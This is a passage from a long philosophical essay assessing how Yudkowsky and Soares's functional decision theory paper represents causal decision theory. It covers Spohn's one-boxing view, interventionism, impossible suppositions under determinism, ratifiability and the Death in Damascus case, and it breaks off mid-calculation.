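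This holds for the standard verdicts. The twin's choice, the smoker's lesion and the termites are all outside the agent's influence, as the contents of box B are, so their probabilities stay the same under every formula. When the boxes are transparent, the agent's credence that box B is full is simply 1, and she takes the extra $1,000. (Cases in which CDT's advice changes with the agent's expectations about her own choice raise separate questions about deliberation.)

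Causal decision theorists do disagree about some stranger cases. Gallow discusses another of Hedden's examples, in which an agent is almost certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. She must take one of two bets on the claim that the laws and the initial state of the universe together entail that she takes bet A. Bet A wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $10 if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. So if she takes A, she is almost certain to win $1, and if she takes B, she is certain to lose $1.

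Some philosophers think that if the agent had chosen differently, the microscopic details of the past would have been slightly different. If they are right, A would win $1 whatever she in fact does, and every version of CDT recommends A. Others, including Lewis, think the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have broken the actual laws. On their view, an agent who in fact takes B would have lost $10 by taking A. If p is her credence that she will take A, Gibbard and Harper's formula then values A at p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 and B at −$1. A has the higher value only if p is above 9/11.

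The version of CDT does matter here, but no dilemma in the FDT paper is like this. The predictors in the paper fill boxes, send letters and write in appointment books. Philosophers who let the microscopic past vary still hold visible events like these fixed, so they get the usual answers in the paper's dilemmas.

Two other works suggest that objections to CDT needn't depend on Pearl's version. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, uses Lewis's vocabulary to argue that CDT's dependency hypotheses are "systematically impoverished". Arif Ahmed, an academic critic of CDT, argues in a 2013 *Philosophical Review* article that his counterexample applies to "all extant formulations", according to the abstract in PhilArchive's *References in* listing for CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim in a footnote but give no argument for it, though a worked example using Lewis's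 formula would have taken them half a page.

### A causal decision theorist who takes one box

Footnote 8 covers only versions of CDT that respect the independence relations in the graphs, and at least one prominent causal decision theorist, Wolfgang Spohn, draws a different graph. Spohn developed his own version of CDT in 1976 and was for many years, as he puts it, an ardent two-boxer. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

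He explains his idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the reward depends only on what it detects. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and you can foresee this, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

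Spohn answers by separating the decision from the act. If you really decide before midnight to drink, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. The $10,000 is well worth a few hours of sickness, so you should decide to drink, and then do it.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. In the usual graph, the act and the prediction both affect the outcome, and the act doesn't affect the prediction. Spohn adds a node for the agent's decision, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. All the arrows represent ordinary causes, and none points backwards in time. In this graph, deciding to take one box has the very good effect of filling box B, so a causal decision theorist should decide to take one box. He compares this to the case of a smoker whose desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. She should not have the desire, and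 so should not smoke.

Ellery Eells had used a similar graph in 1982 to argue for taking both boxes. In his version, an unknown common cause affects the prediction directly but affects the act only through the agent's decision. Because she knows what she is deciding, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause or the prediction. Eells and Spohn therefore disagree about whether the decision itself influences the prediction.

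The decision can cause the prediction only if it comes first, but in the usual story the agent starts thinking only after the predictor has left. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa long before anyone asks them. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

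The proposal resembles FDT in that the agent evaluates something that determines her act. But for Spohn this is a decision, a mental event that has to happen early enough to influence the predictor. In FDT, the corresponding node stands for the output of a mathematical function, which doesn't occur at any particular time, so the agent doesn't need to commit early.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that CDT prescribes two-boxing, which is wrong about Spohn's version. They acknowledge that version only by citing his paper. The fault is small, because Spohn himself describes two-boxing as the advice of standard CDT. His change of mind also helps their case more than it helps their critics, because he came to find the two-boxer's usual excuse, that the game rewards irrationality, "self-pitying".

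### Problems with interventions

Pearl's version has some difficulties that Lewis's does not. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, describes three of them.

In the technical sense, an intervention on a variable is an event that changes it independently of its other causes in the model. Such an event may be impossible. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines how many boxes she takes, and the predictor makes mistakes only because its evidence about that disposition is imperfect. Then nothing else could change her choice, so "do(one box)" doesn't describe a possible event. But the agent still has a decision to make, as would a robot in her place.

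Interventions can also be possible but irrelevant. If random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box, they count as interventions. But she has no control over them, and she gains nothing by working out what would follow if one occurred.

Schwarz takes his remaining objection from the philosopher Reuben Stern. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two causal hypotheses. Under the first, an intervention and some outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and under the second, they each have a chance of 0.1. The intervention has no influence on the outcome under either hypothesis. But an intervention would be evidence for the first hypothesis, raising her credence in it to 0.9 and her credence in the outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she followed Meek and Glymour's formula, she would be acting on a correlation she knows isn't causal.

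Stern's solution is to let causal models play the role of Lewis's dependency hypotheses:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(O | do(A) & K) × V(O)

The outer sum runs over the causal models K, and the inner sum over the outcomes O. Schwarz points out that the interventions are now redundant. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can use one model in which box B is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. Within each model, she does better by taking both boxes, even if she treats her choice as an ordinary event rather than as an intervention. So the repaired interventionist theory is more or less the theory of Lewis and Skyrms.

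These objections do not change any of the FDT paper's verdicts. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a graph for Newcomb's problem in which the agent's act is a function of her predisposition, and Schwarz says that interventions may be impossible in that situation. But Yudkowsky and Soares use "do" to edit the agent's model, and they compare the result to notes on scratch paper. An agent can make such notes even if nothing could have pushed her into acting differently, and she needn't think about her muscles. Stern's case requires an agent who is unsure of the causal facts, whereas the agents in the paper know them.

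The possibility of interventions matters more for the accusation that CDT requires impossible suppositions, since that accusation concerns what happens to the agent's predisposition when she imagines a different act. It also matters for Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 complaint that CDT doesn't specify where to intervene in a machine. Lewis's and Skyrms's versions of CDT don't need an intervention, but they still need an account of what counts as the machine's act, which isn't trivial to give. In *Posts on decision theory*, an index page of his blog, Schwarz says that explaining what an agent's options are is much harder than people often assume.

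On the same page, Schwarz admits one worry about CDT, which is how exactly to spell it out. Spohn likewise writes that CDT has no commonly agreed version. Yudkowsky and Soares had to choose some version, and Pearl's is easy to follow. They could still have told readers that most of CDT's founders wrote the theory differently.

### Is FDT a kind of CDT?

Schwarz also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares, as he reads them, often describe FDT in a way that would make it a special case of CDT.

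Their general formula for expected utility, which they adapt from Gibbard and Harper, is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o an outcome, U(o) its utility, and x what the agent has observed. The hooked arrow stands for the hypothetical scenario in which she does a. Yudkowsky and Soares say that EDT, CDT and FDT differ only in how they interpret this arrow. They also call FDT "a cousin of CDT", and they often describe an FDT agent as asking what would happen if she acted differently. For example, when she imagines taking two boxes, she imagines that box B is probably empty.

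Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce agree that an act's expected utility depends on what would be true if the agent chose it. If Yudkowsky and Soares agree too, they differ from these causal decision theorists only about what would be true. Schwarz says they should then present FDT as a special case of CDT, perhaps adding that "causal" is a bad name for it.

English allows something like the reading they would need. Gallow imagines that you faced a perfect predictor, took both boxes and won $1,000. It sounds true that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have won a million. But it also sounds true that if you had taken one box, box B would still have been empty and you would have won nothing. If you use the first kind of conditional in Gibbard and Harper's formula, you should take one box. Causal decision theorists intend the second kind,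 which holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice influences, and Gallow thinks this is what makes their theory causal. So FDT could be a version of CDT only if CDT were defined by the formula alone, with the meaning of "if" left open.

Schwarz accepts that a sentence like the one about winning a million can be true when the predictor is very reliable, a point he credits to Terence Horgan. But he thinks the other reading is more natural, especially with a less reliable predictor. He argues that if you took an empty box whose contents you couldn't affect, you would get an empty box. Anyone who denies this is making a claim about what an English sentence means, and Schwarz says the long-run winnings of one-boxers are no evidence for that claim.

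He also has a more decisive reason for rejecting this interpretation of FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case illustrates it. A computer program will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if they expect the agent to pay. Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting payment from someone who would refuse. An agent who follows FDT then calculates that paying costs $1,000 and that refusing has an expected cost of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. So she refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter.

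In the agent's calculation for refusing, 99.91 per cent of the probability belongs to situations in which she never receives a letter, so she has no demand to refuse. But if you suppose that someone refuses, then she refuses in the situation you are supposing. That is trivially true in English, and it is also true of Joyce's imaging. So the agent must be supposing that her decision function returns "refuse" when its input is a letter, rather than that she refuses. Similarly, when she considers taking both transparent boxes after seeing a million, she mostly imagines situations in which she sees an empty box.

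Schwarz therefore advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop all their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to define FDT as evaluating an act by supposing that FDT outputs it. Their formal definition in the preprint already does roughly this, since the agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, but elsewhere they still make claims about what would happen if she acted differently. Comparing their formula with Joyce's would have made the difference clear, because Joyce requires that the agent does A in every world she considers when she supposes A.

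### Joyce's theorem

The same requirement is a problem for the claim that FDT inherits Joyce's representation theorem. Joyce intended the theorem's axioms to suit both causal and evidential decision theorists. In his view, the two groups agree about how to value prospects and disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT only adds another perspective, so the theorem applies to it too.

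Schwarz replies that FDT conflicts with the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem. One is that an agent's credences must still obey the laws of probability after she supposes something. An agent who follows FDT supposes a mathematical falsehood, that her decision function returns something it doesn't. Presumably she remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, some of which logically entail that her supposition is false. Her credences then violate the laws of probability, because she is certain of those axioms and also of something they rule out.

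The other condition is that supposing A must make her certain of A. The figures above show that, in the blackmail case, an agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing is almost certain that she won't refuse anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer the point about arithmetic. In their graphs, the output of the decision function is a variable, and changing it by hand yields an ordinary probability distribution over the graph's variables. The difficulty returns if the graph also includes the mathematical facts that determine the output, and they have no general method for that case.

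The blackmail example is harder to answer because it comes from their own paper. The difficulty it raises doesn't affect every problem. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent who supposes that her function returns "one box" becomes certain that she takes one box. They might also avoid the difficulty by having the agent choose among policies, which they say is their preferred formulation. Someone who never gets a letter can still have a policy of refusing if she gets one. But they would then need to show that Joyce's axioms hold for preferences among policies, and they don't attempt this. Their case relies on the generality of the theorem and on a passage where Joyce compares causal with evidential decision theory.

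Schwarz doesn't think FDT needs a representation theorem. He raises the issue only because Yudkowsky and Soares said FDT already had one.

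## Does causal decision theory ask us to imagine the impossible?

The sentence Schwarz objects to comes from a passage about dominance. Two-boxers often argue that taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it gets the agent $1,000 more whatever box B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed. They equate this with changing her act without changing how her decision function behaves, and liken it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336.

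Schwarz doesn't think any causal decision theorist asks us to imagine the impossible. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we consider a situation in which your decision function outputs one-boxing. If box B is empty in that situation, the predictor has made a mistake, as she has before. We don't imagine that your function outputs two-boxing, that you have complete control over your behaviour, and that you take one box anyway. He thinks the theories of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly avoid impossible suppositions, and that Pearl's plausibly does too.

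The two sides seem to use "decision function" differently. Yudkowsky and Soares mean a particular mathematical function, which logically must give the same output for the same input. Schwarz seems to mean whatever function describes the agent's choices, so if she had chosen differently, a different function would have described her choices.

The imagined one-boxer doesn't have to be impossible on either reading. Suppose the function that an agent normally computes returns "two boxes". She could still take one box if her brain computed it wrongly this time, or if she were a slightly different person. Likewise, a faulty calculator can display 3159, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that a cosmic ray might upset a calculator's circuits. A contradiction arises only if the imagined agent has to compute her actual function correctly and also act against its output, which the dominance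 argument doesn't require.

Yudkowsky and Soares could have answered the dominance argument without the calculator, because their main point is that every theory has its own notion of dominance. If we compare acts by what we would expect on learning of them, abstaining "dominates" smoking in the lesion case. The two-boxer's comparison already assumes that we should hold the prediction fixed, so it isn't independent support for CDT. She can accept this without conceding that she has imagined anything impossible.

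### What stays fixed in the graph

The best evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's description is their own causal graph of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's predisposition influences both her act and the prediction. Intervening to set her act to "one box" doesn't change her predisposition, because it is upstream of the act. So if she is predisposed to take both boxes, she is imagining a person with that predisposition who takes one. The description therefore fits the graph if we replace "decision function" with "predisposition".

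But a predisposition is a state of a person, and people sometimes act against their predispositions. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, noting that their results would hold even if predisposition and act were imperfectly correlated. The output of a mathematical function appears only in their graph for an FDT agent, where it replaces the predisposition. With the calculator comparison, they fault the CDT agent for mishandling this output, which isn't in her own graph.

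Some philosophers do think the agent can break the link between her predisposition and her act. In an appendix to *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow says that Meek and Glymour add to their interventionist formula the assumption that she has an unpredictable will, which can interrupt the world's usual causal order. This assumption is a bold claim about free will, but it isn't contradictory. Gallow rejects it because he thinks the past influences free choices and makes them predictable.

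### Predictors who make mistakes

In Lewis's version of CDT, the agent considers each act together with each hypothesis about box B. In one combination, she takes only box B and it is empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, this happens to 1 in 100 agents who take only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares include this outcome in their own probability model, which has a variable for whether the prediction is accurate. An FDT agent considers this outcome too and gives it a probability of 1 per cent.

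A better complaint is that CDT gives this outcome a strange weight. Take the agent from the earlier example, who is 10 per cent confident that she will take one box and has a credence of 0.892 that box B is empty. When she supposes she takes one box, she keeps that credence, so the predictor is wrong in the supposed situation with probability 0.892. When she supposes she takes both, that probability is 0.108. Yet she believes the predictor errs only 1 per cent of the time.

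A causal decision theorist would reply that 0.892 is the agent's degree of belief about what is in a box she can't affect, not a forecast of how often the predictor fails one-boxers. She keeps that degree of belief when she considers an act she probably won't perform. Nothing in this is impossible, though people can reasonably disagree about whether it is a good way to choose.

### Predictors who never do

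Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case later in their paper, under the heading "Impossible Interventions", using a perfect predictor. They imagine stopping Carl, an agent who follows CDT, as he walks away with $1,000, and asking him what would have happened if he had taken one box. He says he would have left with nothing. So he is imagining a scenario in which a predictor he knows to be perfect made a mistake.

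Yudkowsky and Soares find the same problem in the termite case. Suppose Carl has termites, receives the letter and refuses to pay. If he imagines having paid, he imagines still having termites and still receiving the letter. The letter would then have been false, even though its sender never errs. They conclude that EDT agents preserve too many correlations between their acts and the world, and that CDT agents break too many. They blame the same flaw in CDT for its trouble with a Death who can predict where his victims will flee.

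Whether Carl has imagined something impossible depends on what "perfect" means. It could mean only that the predictor never in fact makes a mistake. Gallow discusses a case like this in *Decision and foreknowledge*. An agent must take either the left or the right of two boxes. Both hold $100 if a predictor expected her to take the left one, and $10 if the predictor expected her to take the right one. She is certain that the prediction is accurate.

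An agent who follows EDT takes the left box, since she expects $100 from it and only $10 from the other. Under CDT, she has no reason to prefer either box, because each is worth $100p + $10(1 − p), where p is her credence that she will choose the left one. To see that her choice makes no difference to how much money she gets, she has to imagine choosing the right box when both hold $100. Her credence in that combination is zero, because the prediction would then be wrong. But a situation can be possible even if she is certain that it isn't actual.

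Gallow also distinguishes what an agent knows from what is inevitable. Suppose an oracle who can see the future tells you that you will take $1 when you could take $100. If she is right, you may know that you will take the $1. But if you had taken the $100, either she would have been wrong or she would have told you something else. Either way, you would not have known that you would take the $1. Carl can likewise know that the prediction is correct without having to assume that it would still have been correct if he had chosen differently.

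### When the past settles the choice

The case is harder if determinism makes the predictor infallible. Suppose she examined the agent yesterday and used the laws of nature to work out that the agent would take both boxes. If the agent had taken one box and found it empty, the laws, the past or the predictor's work would have had to be different.

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, sets out the general puzzle. If the laws are deterministic and you in fact choose act A, these four claims are all plausible, but they can't all be true:

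- If you hadn't chosen A, nothing would have violated the laws of nature.
- If you hadn't chosen A, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If you hadn't chosen A, something that is in fact true would have been false.
- Whatever follows from things that would have been the case would also have been the case.

The laws and the initial conditions together entail every truth, including that you choose A. So if both would have stayed the same had you not chosen A, then you would have chosen A even if you hadn't.

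Lewis's small miracles break the laws, so he gave up the first claim. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed gives the example of Nixon, who doesn't press a button on his washing machine. In the imagined world where he does press it, perhaps one extra neuron fires in his brain, and everything afterwards follows the usual laws.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would correctly work out that the agent is going to take both boxes. A neuron would then miraculously fire in violation of the laws of nature, and the agent would decide to take only one box and find it empty. This is physically impossible but logically possible, because the laws could have been different. The agent also doesn't have to act against her own decision, since the miracle can change what she decides.

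The philosopher Cian Dorr and others instead let the past vary, all the way back to the initial conditions. But then a predictor who had measured the past correctly would have predicted the different choice. If box B is still empty, she must have made a mistake, so she is no longer infallible.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

Ahmed argues that CDT gives bad advice to people who believe in determinism. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, an agent called Suzie must raise or lower her hand. In doing so, she bets on whether the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now lower her hand.

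| Act | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

The payoffs are the same as in Hedden's example, but here the proposition refers to the laws of the actual world, so its truth depends only on what the world was like on that day. On Lewis's view, the world would have been the same on that day whatever Suzie did. Raising her hand is therefore $9 better whether the proposition is true or false, and CDT recommends it. But if she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so she is certain to lose $1, whereas she is certain to win $1 if she lowers it.

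A committed two-boxer might accept this result, because the distant past acts like a perfect predictor and she already accepts that two-boxers leave with less money when they face one. A bet on the laws is a harder case for her. In the version that Gallow adapts from Ahmed, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that there are no miracles. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one.

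Suppose you take A, which pays $10. On Lewis's view, there would have been a miracle if you had taken B, so B would have paid $11. Now suppose you take B, which pays $1. There would have been a miracle if you had taken A, so A would have paid nothing. B is $1 better in both cases, so CDT recommends B, which is a bet on a miracle that you are certain won't happen. On Dorr's view, the same problem arises for a bet on the initial conditions.

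In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a discussion of Ahmed's book, Schwarz calls these arguments "a powerful challenge to CDT". Gallow reports that some philosophers have modified CDT in response. Others deny that these are genuine decisions, or distrust our judgements about such outlandish cases. In 2016, Joyce replied to a related objection, that CDT might advise an agent who takes determinism seriously to bet on something impossible.

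### Is the theory of "if" to blame?

Another response is that the theory of counterfactuals is at fault, and that CDT can use a better one. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, presents this as a problem for the classic version of CDT, which relies on counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, discuss a scientist who must endorse or deny some deterministic laws and cares only about being right.

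If the scientist uses Lewis's miracles to work out what would have happened, any situation in which she would be right to endorse the laws is also one in which she would be right to deny them. For example, if she endorses them and they are true, they would have been false if she had denied them. So CDT lets her deny laws that she is almost sure are true. But she could instead use two dependency hypotheses, that the laws are true and that they are false. If her credence in the laws is 0.99, and being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, then endorsing them is worth 0.99 and denying them 0.01.

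Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to justify this choice of hypotheses. The first is to treat the bet as a bet on the laws of the actual world, which stay the same when we imagine a different act. The second, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Nolan, is to add impossible worlds to CDT. The scientist imagines a world that has the actual past and laws, but in which she does what they rule out. Apart from that local impossibility, the world is as normal as it can be.

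So at least two defenders of CDT are willing to have agents imagine the impossible. This partly answers Schwarz's "Who says that?", though they wrote after he asked. They also offer an alternative without impossible worlds, and they don't suggest agents need such worlds when a predictor is merely reliable.

Schwarz had noticed the difficulty himself in a 2014 blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*. He points out that we can't hold both the past and the laws fixed while we vary the choice, although we control neither. He considers a way out based on Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which the agent assigns an outcome directly to each pair of an act and a state. She then doesn't need to find a possible situation in which she performs the act. But Schwarz worries that the outcomes would be either incomplete or inconsistent. An outcome that includes the past, the laws and the act contains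 a contradiction, and he doesn't know how an agent could assign a value to it. His later reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore more convincing for fallible predictors than for deterministic worlds.

Gallow's theory of conditionals keeps both the laws and the initial conditions fixed. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz describes how it handles a bet that something violates the actual laws. The model has one variable for whether you bet and another for whether there is a violation, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and your payoff is their product. There is in fact no violation, and your betting has no influence on that, so if you had bet you would have won 1 × 0 = 0. But Gallow then can't keep both of the other claims in his puzzle. If our choices are to make any difference, he must give up the principle that whatever follows from what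 would have been the case would also have been the case.

Adam Elga is less hopeful. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, he argues that no theory that evaluates acts by supposing them can deliver both results that causal decision theorists want, which are betting sensibly on the laws of nature and taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem whose payoffs depend on those laws.

Gallow also blames theories of supposition for some of the problems that foreknowledge seems to raise for CDT. By foreknowledge he means knowledge of a future event that is caused by the event itself, such as knowledge from an oracle's vision. In one example from *Decision and foreknowledge*, an agent can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. An oracle has told her that it will land tails. If she uses the coin's chances to calculate what would happen if she bet, the bet is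 worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so she makes a bet that she knows she will lose. Gallow replies that she should hold the result fixed because her betting has no influence on how the coin lands, which makes the bet worth −$50.

His argument doesn't transfer directly to Newcomb's problem, because the agent's choice there does not cause the prediction. If the predictor could literally see the future, the choice would cause the contents of box B, and an agent who follows CDT would take one box.

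### Impossible suppositions in FDT

FDT requires an agent to suppose something impossible in every choice, even when there is no predictor. If she can take $1 or $100 and her decision function returns "$100", she evaluates taking the $1 by supposing that the function returns "$1". Under CDT, she only has to suppose that she picks up the smaller note.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false without knowing whether it is. But Fiona, their example of an agent who follows FDT, is already almost sure that her function returns "one box" when she asks what would happen if it returned "two boxes". They compare her question to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians have proved, were false.

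Schwarz doubts that ordinary mathematical reasoning helps here. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. Since everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, Fiona would have to accept that if her function returned "two boxes", box B would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars or a round square.

He also asks whether FDT's answers in other problems would change if its answer in one problem were different. If so, an agent might have to choose an act because of the benefits of another act in an unrelated problem. He wonders why the agent doesn't simply suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box. Such people are possible, even if they don't follow FDT.

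Yudkowsky and Soares's best defence is that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can take only one act, just as her function can return only one output. They argue that any principled objection to saying she controls the output would also count against saying she controls the act. They grant that the hypotheticals in both theories "contain impossibilities", and say that the only difference is practical, because FDT agents end up richer.

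The comparison is fair as far as determinism goes, but a neuron firing in violation of our laws of nature is only physically impossible, while a function returning something other than what it returns is logically impossible.

In his 2026 post, Adelstein gives two reasons to think that FDT is worse off than CDT. One is that CDT doesn't hold the initial conditions fixed, so an agent who follows it never has to imagine that they determine one act while she performs another. But her act has no causal influence on the initial conditions, which is a good reason to hold them fixed, and Lewis did. Causal decision theorists who let them vary have to deal with Gallow's bet on the initial conditions.

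Adelstein's other reason is stronger. Even if a CDT agent imagines something impossible, the impossible part is usually irrelevant to her decision. She needs to know that an empty box would pay her nothing, but not how the laws came to be broken. An FDT agent, however, has to know what else would change if her function returned a different output. If the predictor runs a program similar but not identical to hers, her choice depends on whether its output would change too.

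### A verdict for each kind of predictor

Whether Yudkowsky and Soares describe CDT correctly depends on what it would take for the agent to choose only box B and find it empty.

| Predictor | What this would take | Is it impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| Right 99 per cent of the time | an ordinary mistake | no |
| Never wrong, but able to be | a mistake that never in fact happens | no |
| Works from the past and deterministic laws | a small miracle, a mistake about a slightly different past, or an impossible world | physically, with Lewis's miracles; logically, only with impossible worlds |
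| Unable to err under any supposition | a contradiction | yes |

If the predictor could not err under any supposition and box B were already empty, the agent could not take only that box. A causal decision theorist could then say that the agent no longer has a choice.

The calculator comparison appears in a discussion of the standard problem, where the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, so Schwarz is correct that it misdescribes CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a real difficulty under "Impossible Interventions", where the predictor is perfect. Causal decision theorists still disagree about how to solve it.

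## Do these texts ignore ratifiability and deliberation?

Yudkowsky and Soares's most elaborate case against CDT is a story about a traveller whose movements Death can predict. Under CDT, her best option depends on what she expects to do, and as soon as she expects to take it, a different option looks better. Philosophers have discussed such decisions since 1978, using two related ideas. The first is ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure she will choose it. The second is that an agent learns what she is likely to do as she deliberates, and perhaps should use that evidence before acting.

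Yudkowsky and Soares discuss both ratifiability and deliberation and cite the main authors. Schwarz's complaint about missing replies would be hard to answer if they had not. They report those authors' conclusions less reliably, and they hardly engage with the reasons causal decision theorists give for resisting Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion.

### Two repairs for EDT

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who did most to develop EDT, introduced ratifiability to repair it. He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it, since something can always stop an agent from doing what she decided. An option is ratifiable if, supposing she has finally decided on it, performing it would still be at least as good as performing any alternative.

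If an agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box, and the predictor is right about 99 per cent of such decisions, then Box B is almost certainly full, whatever she does next.

- Performing one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Performing two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

So one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both boxes, box B is probably empty. Actually taking both is then worth $11,000, and taking only box B is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. An evidential decision theorist who accepts only ratifiable options will therefore take both boxes. By the same reasoning, she will smoke in the lesion case.

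Ellery Eells's tickle defence, in which the smoker notices her craving, has the same aim. His more general "metatickle" defence relies on the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. If a lesion or predisposition can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires, then once she knows these, the act gives her no further evidence about its hidden causes.

This requires a lot of self-knowledge. Eells assumed that the agent has access to a proposition that fully describes her beliefs and desires. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Lewis and Skyrms argued that such attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT fail, but Huttegger has recently tried again, using a theory of deliberation.

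Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge both repairs and say that either one yields a version of EDT that recommends smoking and taking both boxes. In an odd footnote, they suggest that both repairs can be seen as ways of pushing the agent's credence that she will one-box down to zero. Jeffrey's test doesn't require that credence to be zero. In the sums above, two-boxing wins even if the agent starts out quite unsure of what she will do.

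Yudkowsky and Soares also say that neither repair helps with the termite letter, since an agent who follows EDT pays even if she knows she is going to pay. Whether they are right about Jeffrey's test depends on what the letter's sender can foresee. Suppose the agent decides to pay but refuses at the last moment. If the sender foresaw the refusal, the letter means that she has termites, so refusing goes with a loss of $1,000,000 and paying with a loss of $1,000, which makes paying ratifiable. If the sender foresaw only the decision, the letter means that she has no termites, and refusing would save her $1,000. Paying then fails the test, and refusing passes. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate an infallible predictor whose letter is true of what the agent actually does, so their claim holds for their version of the case.

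### Deliberation as a source of evidence

Causal decision theorists don't need ratifiability to justify taking both boxes. They became interested in it because of decisions in which no option is ratifiable, such as Gibbard and Harper's 1978 case of the man who met Death in Damascus. Armendt notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that Skyrms's 1982 "mean demon" example has the same form, and that Skyrms used it in an early discussion of how an agent's beliefs change as she deliberates. Skyrms developed the idea in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, and Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) built on it.

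Joyce (2012), *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, responds to Andy Egan's apparent counterexamples to CDT. In one, Murder Lesion, you have a gun aimed at a despot, Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −30 because he would take revenge on the country, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes it easier to go through with shooting but also makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss, while one in ten people without it can, and they always hit.

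At the start, your credence that you have the lesion is 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Egan concluded that CDT requires you to shoot. He thought most people would find that irrational, because being about to shoot suggests that you have the lesion and will miss.

Joyce replies that CDT does not require an agent to act on her initial credences. He compares Egan's agent to a blackjack player who is free to look at her face-down card but works out the odds and asks for another card without looking. Her calculation may be correct, but she would be foolish to act on it. Under his principle of Full Information, an agent should act on her estimates only if they take account of all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

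In Murder Lesion, some of that evidence comes from your own calculation. When you notice that shooting looks better, you should become more confident that you will shoot, because you think you are free to do what seems best. That should make you more confident that you have the lesion, which lowers the value of shooting. The process ends when your credence in the lesion reaches 0.25, because 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0. Shooting and not shooting then look equally good, which Joyce thinks is the correct result.

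Ratifiability and deliberation make no difference in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is $1,000 better at every credence. Joyce thinks this explains why the role of deliberation was so easy to miss, since causal decision theorists developed their theory in response to that problem. He admits that they "often misleadingly speak as if only initial probabilities matter", citing Lewis, so an outsider who read Lewis that way would have some excuse.

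For the same reason, an account of CDT that left out deliberation would give the right answers in every dilemma in the FDT paper except Death in Damascus.

### Death in Damascus

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. He follows an appointment book that he wrote after perfectly predicting where she would be. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. She survives if she and Death are in different cities tomorrow, and she values survival at $1,000,000.

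| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Let p be her credence that she will stay. Because Death is a perfect predictor, p is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. Her act does not causally influence the appointment book, so under CDT she uses the same p to evaluate both options.

- Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000,000
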